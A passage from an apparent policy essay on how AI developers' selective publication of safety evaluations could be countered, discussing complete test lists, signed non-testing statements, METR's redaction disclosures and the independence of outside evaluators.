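A complete list of tests, with or without results, would deal with selective publication more directly. Readers could see how many attempts lay behind one good score. The list would have to identify the model version used in each test. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets, Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety evaluations, though it described the changes. The sheets also record that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills on both a near-final version and one that refused fewer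 requests.

It isn't obvious what should count as a test. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 couldn't automate the company's AI research, relying partly on a senior official's judgement, which was based on how staff used the model every day. It also ran task-based evaluations but did not use them for that decision. A list of formal tests would have left out some of the most important evidence.

Signed statements would be most useful where outsiders know least. Suppose developers who haven't run a test can sign a statement saying so, and nobody dares to sign falsely. Every developer without a test then signs, so any that refuses must have a result. In the second worked case, the chance that a refuser has a bad result is 50%, compared with 12% when nobody could sign. For developers who sign, the estimate returns to 10%, and outsiders can rightly criticise them for not testing. In the third case,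 where developers often withhold good results, the chance for a refuser is still only 14%.

The difficulty is that this assumes nobody signs falsely. For that to hold, a lie would have to be punishable and someone would have to be able to discover it, most likely through a whistleblower, a leak or records the company is legally required to keep. METR has tried a private version of this approach. For its 2025 review, it asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind its assessment, and also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, so outsiders could tell only that it had asked the right questions.

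Outside evaluators can help readers by saying that something is missing, even if they can't say what, but often they weren't allowed to. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside evaluators could publish freely about a released model, but that their results from testing before release were confidential or needed its approval. OpenAI also made the final decision on what its system cards included. If a card didn't mention a danger, readers couldn't infer that the evaluators had found none.

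METR now attaches a statement to its reviews explaining what the company could remove and whether it did. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and that it redacted nothing. That is reassuring about the published review, but readers might never learn of a review that a company had vetoed, because a veto, unlike a redaction, leaves no published text with visible omissions. For its November reviews, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them.

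If METR includes such a statement in every review, and readers know this, a review without one would suggest that METR couldn't truthfully write it. METR has no obvious reason to leave out a reassuring statement that is true.

This works only if evaluators would speak up. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An evaluator in that position may be slow to say that a redaction was unjustified. Access also varies between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four assessors but found that they fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive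 had pledged in September.

The threat of losing access is a weakness, though a developer would find it hard to hide that it had carried out the threat. If Anthropic ended METR's access in the middle of an assessment, outsiders would know that there was something to assess and that the company had stopped the assessment. That would be much stronger evidence than an omission from a system card.
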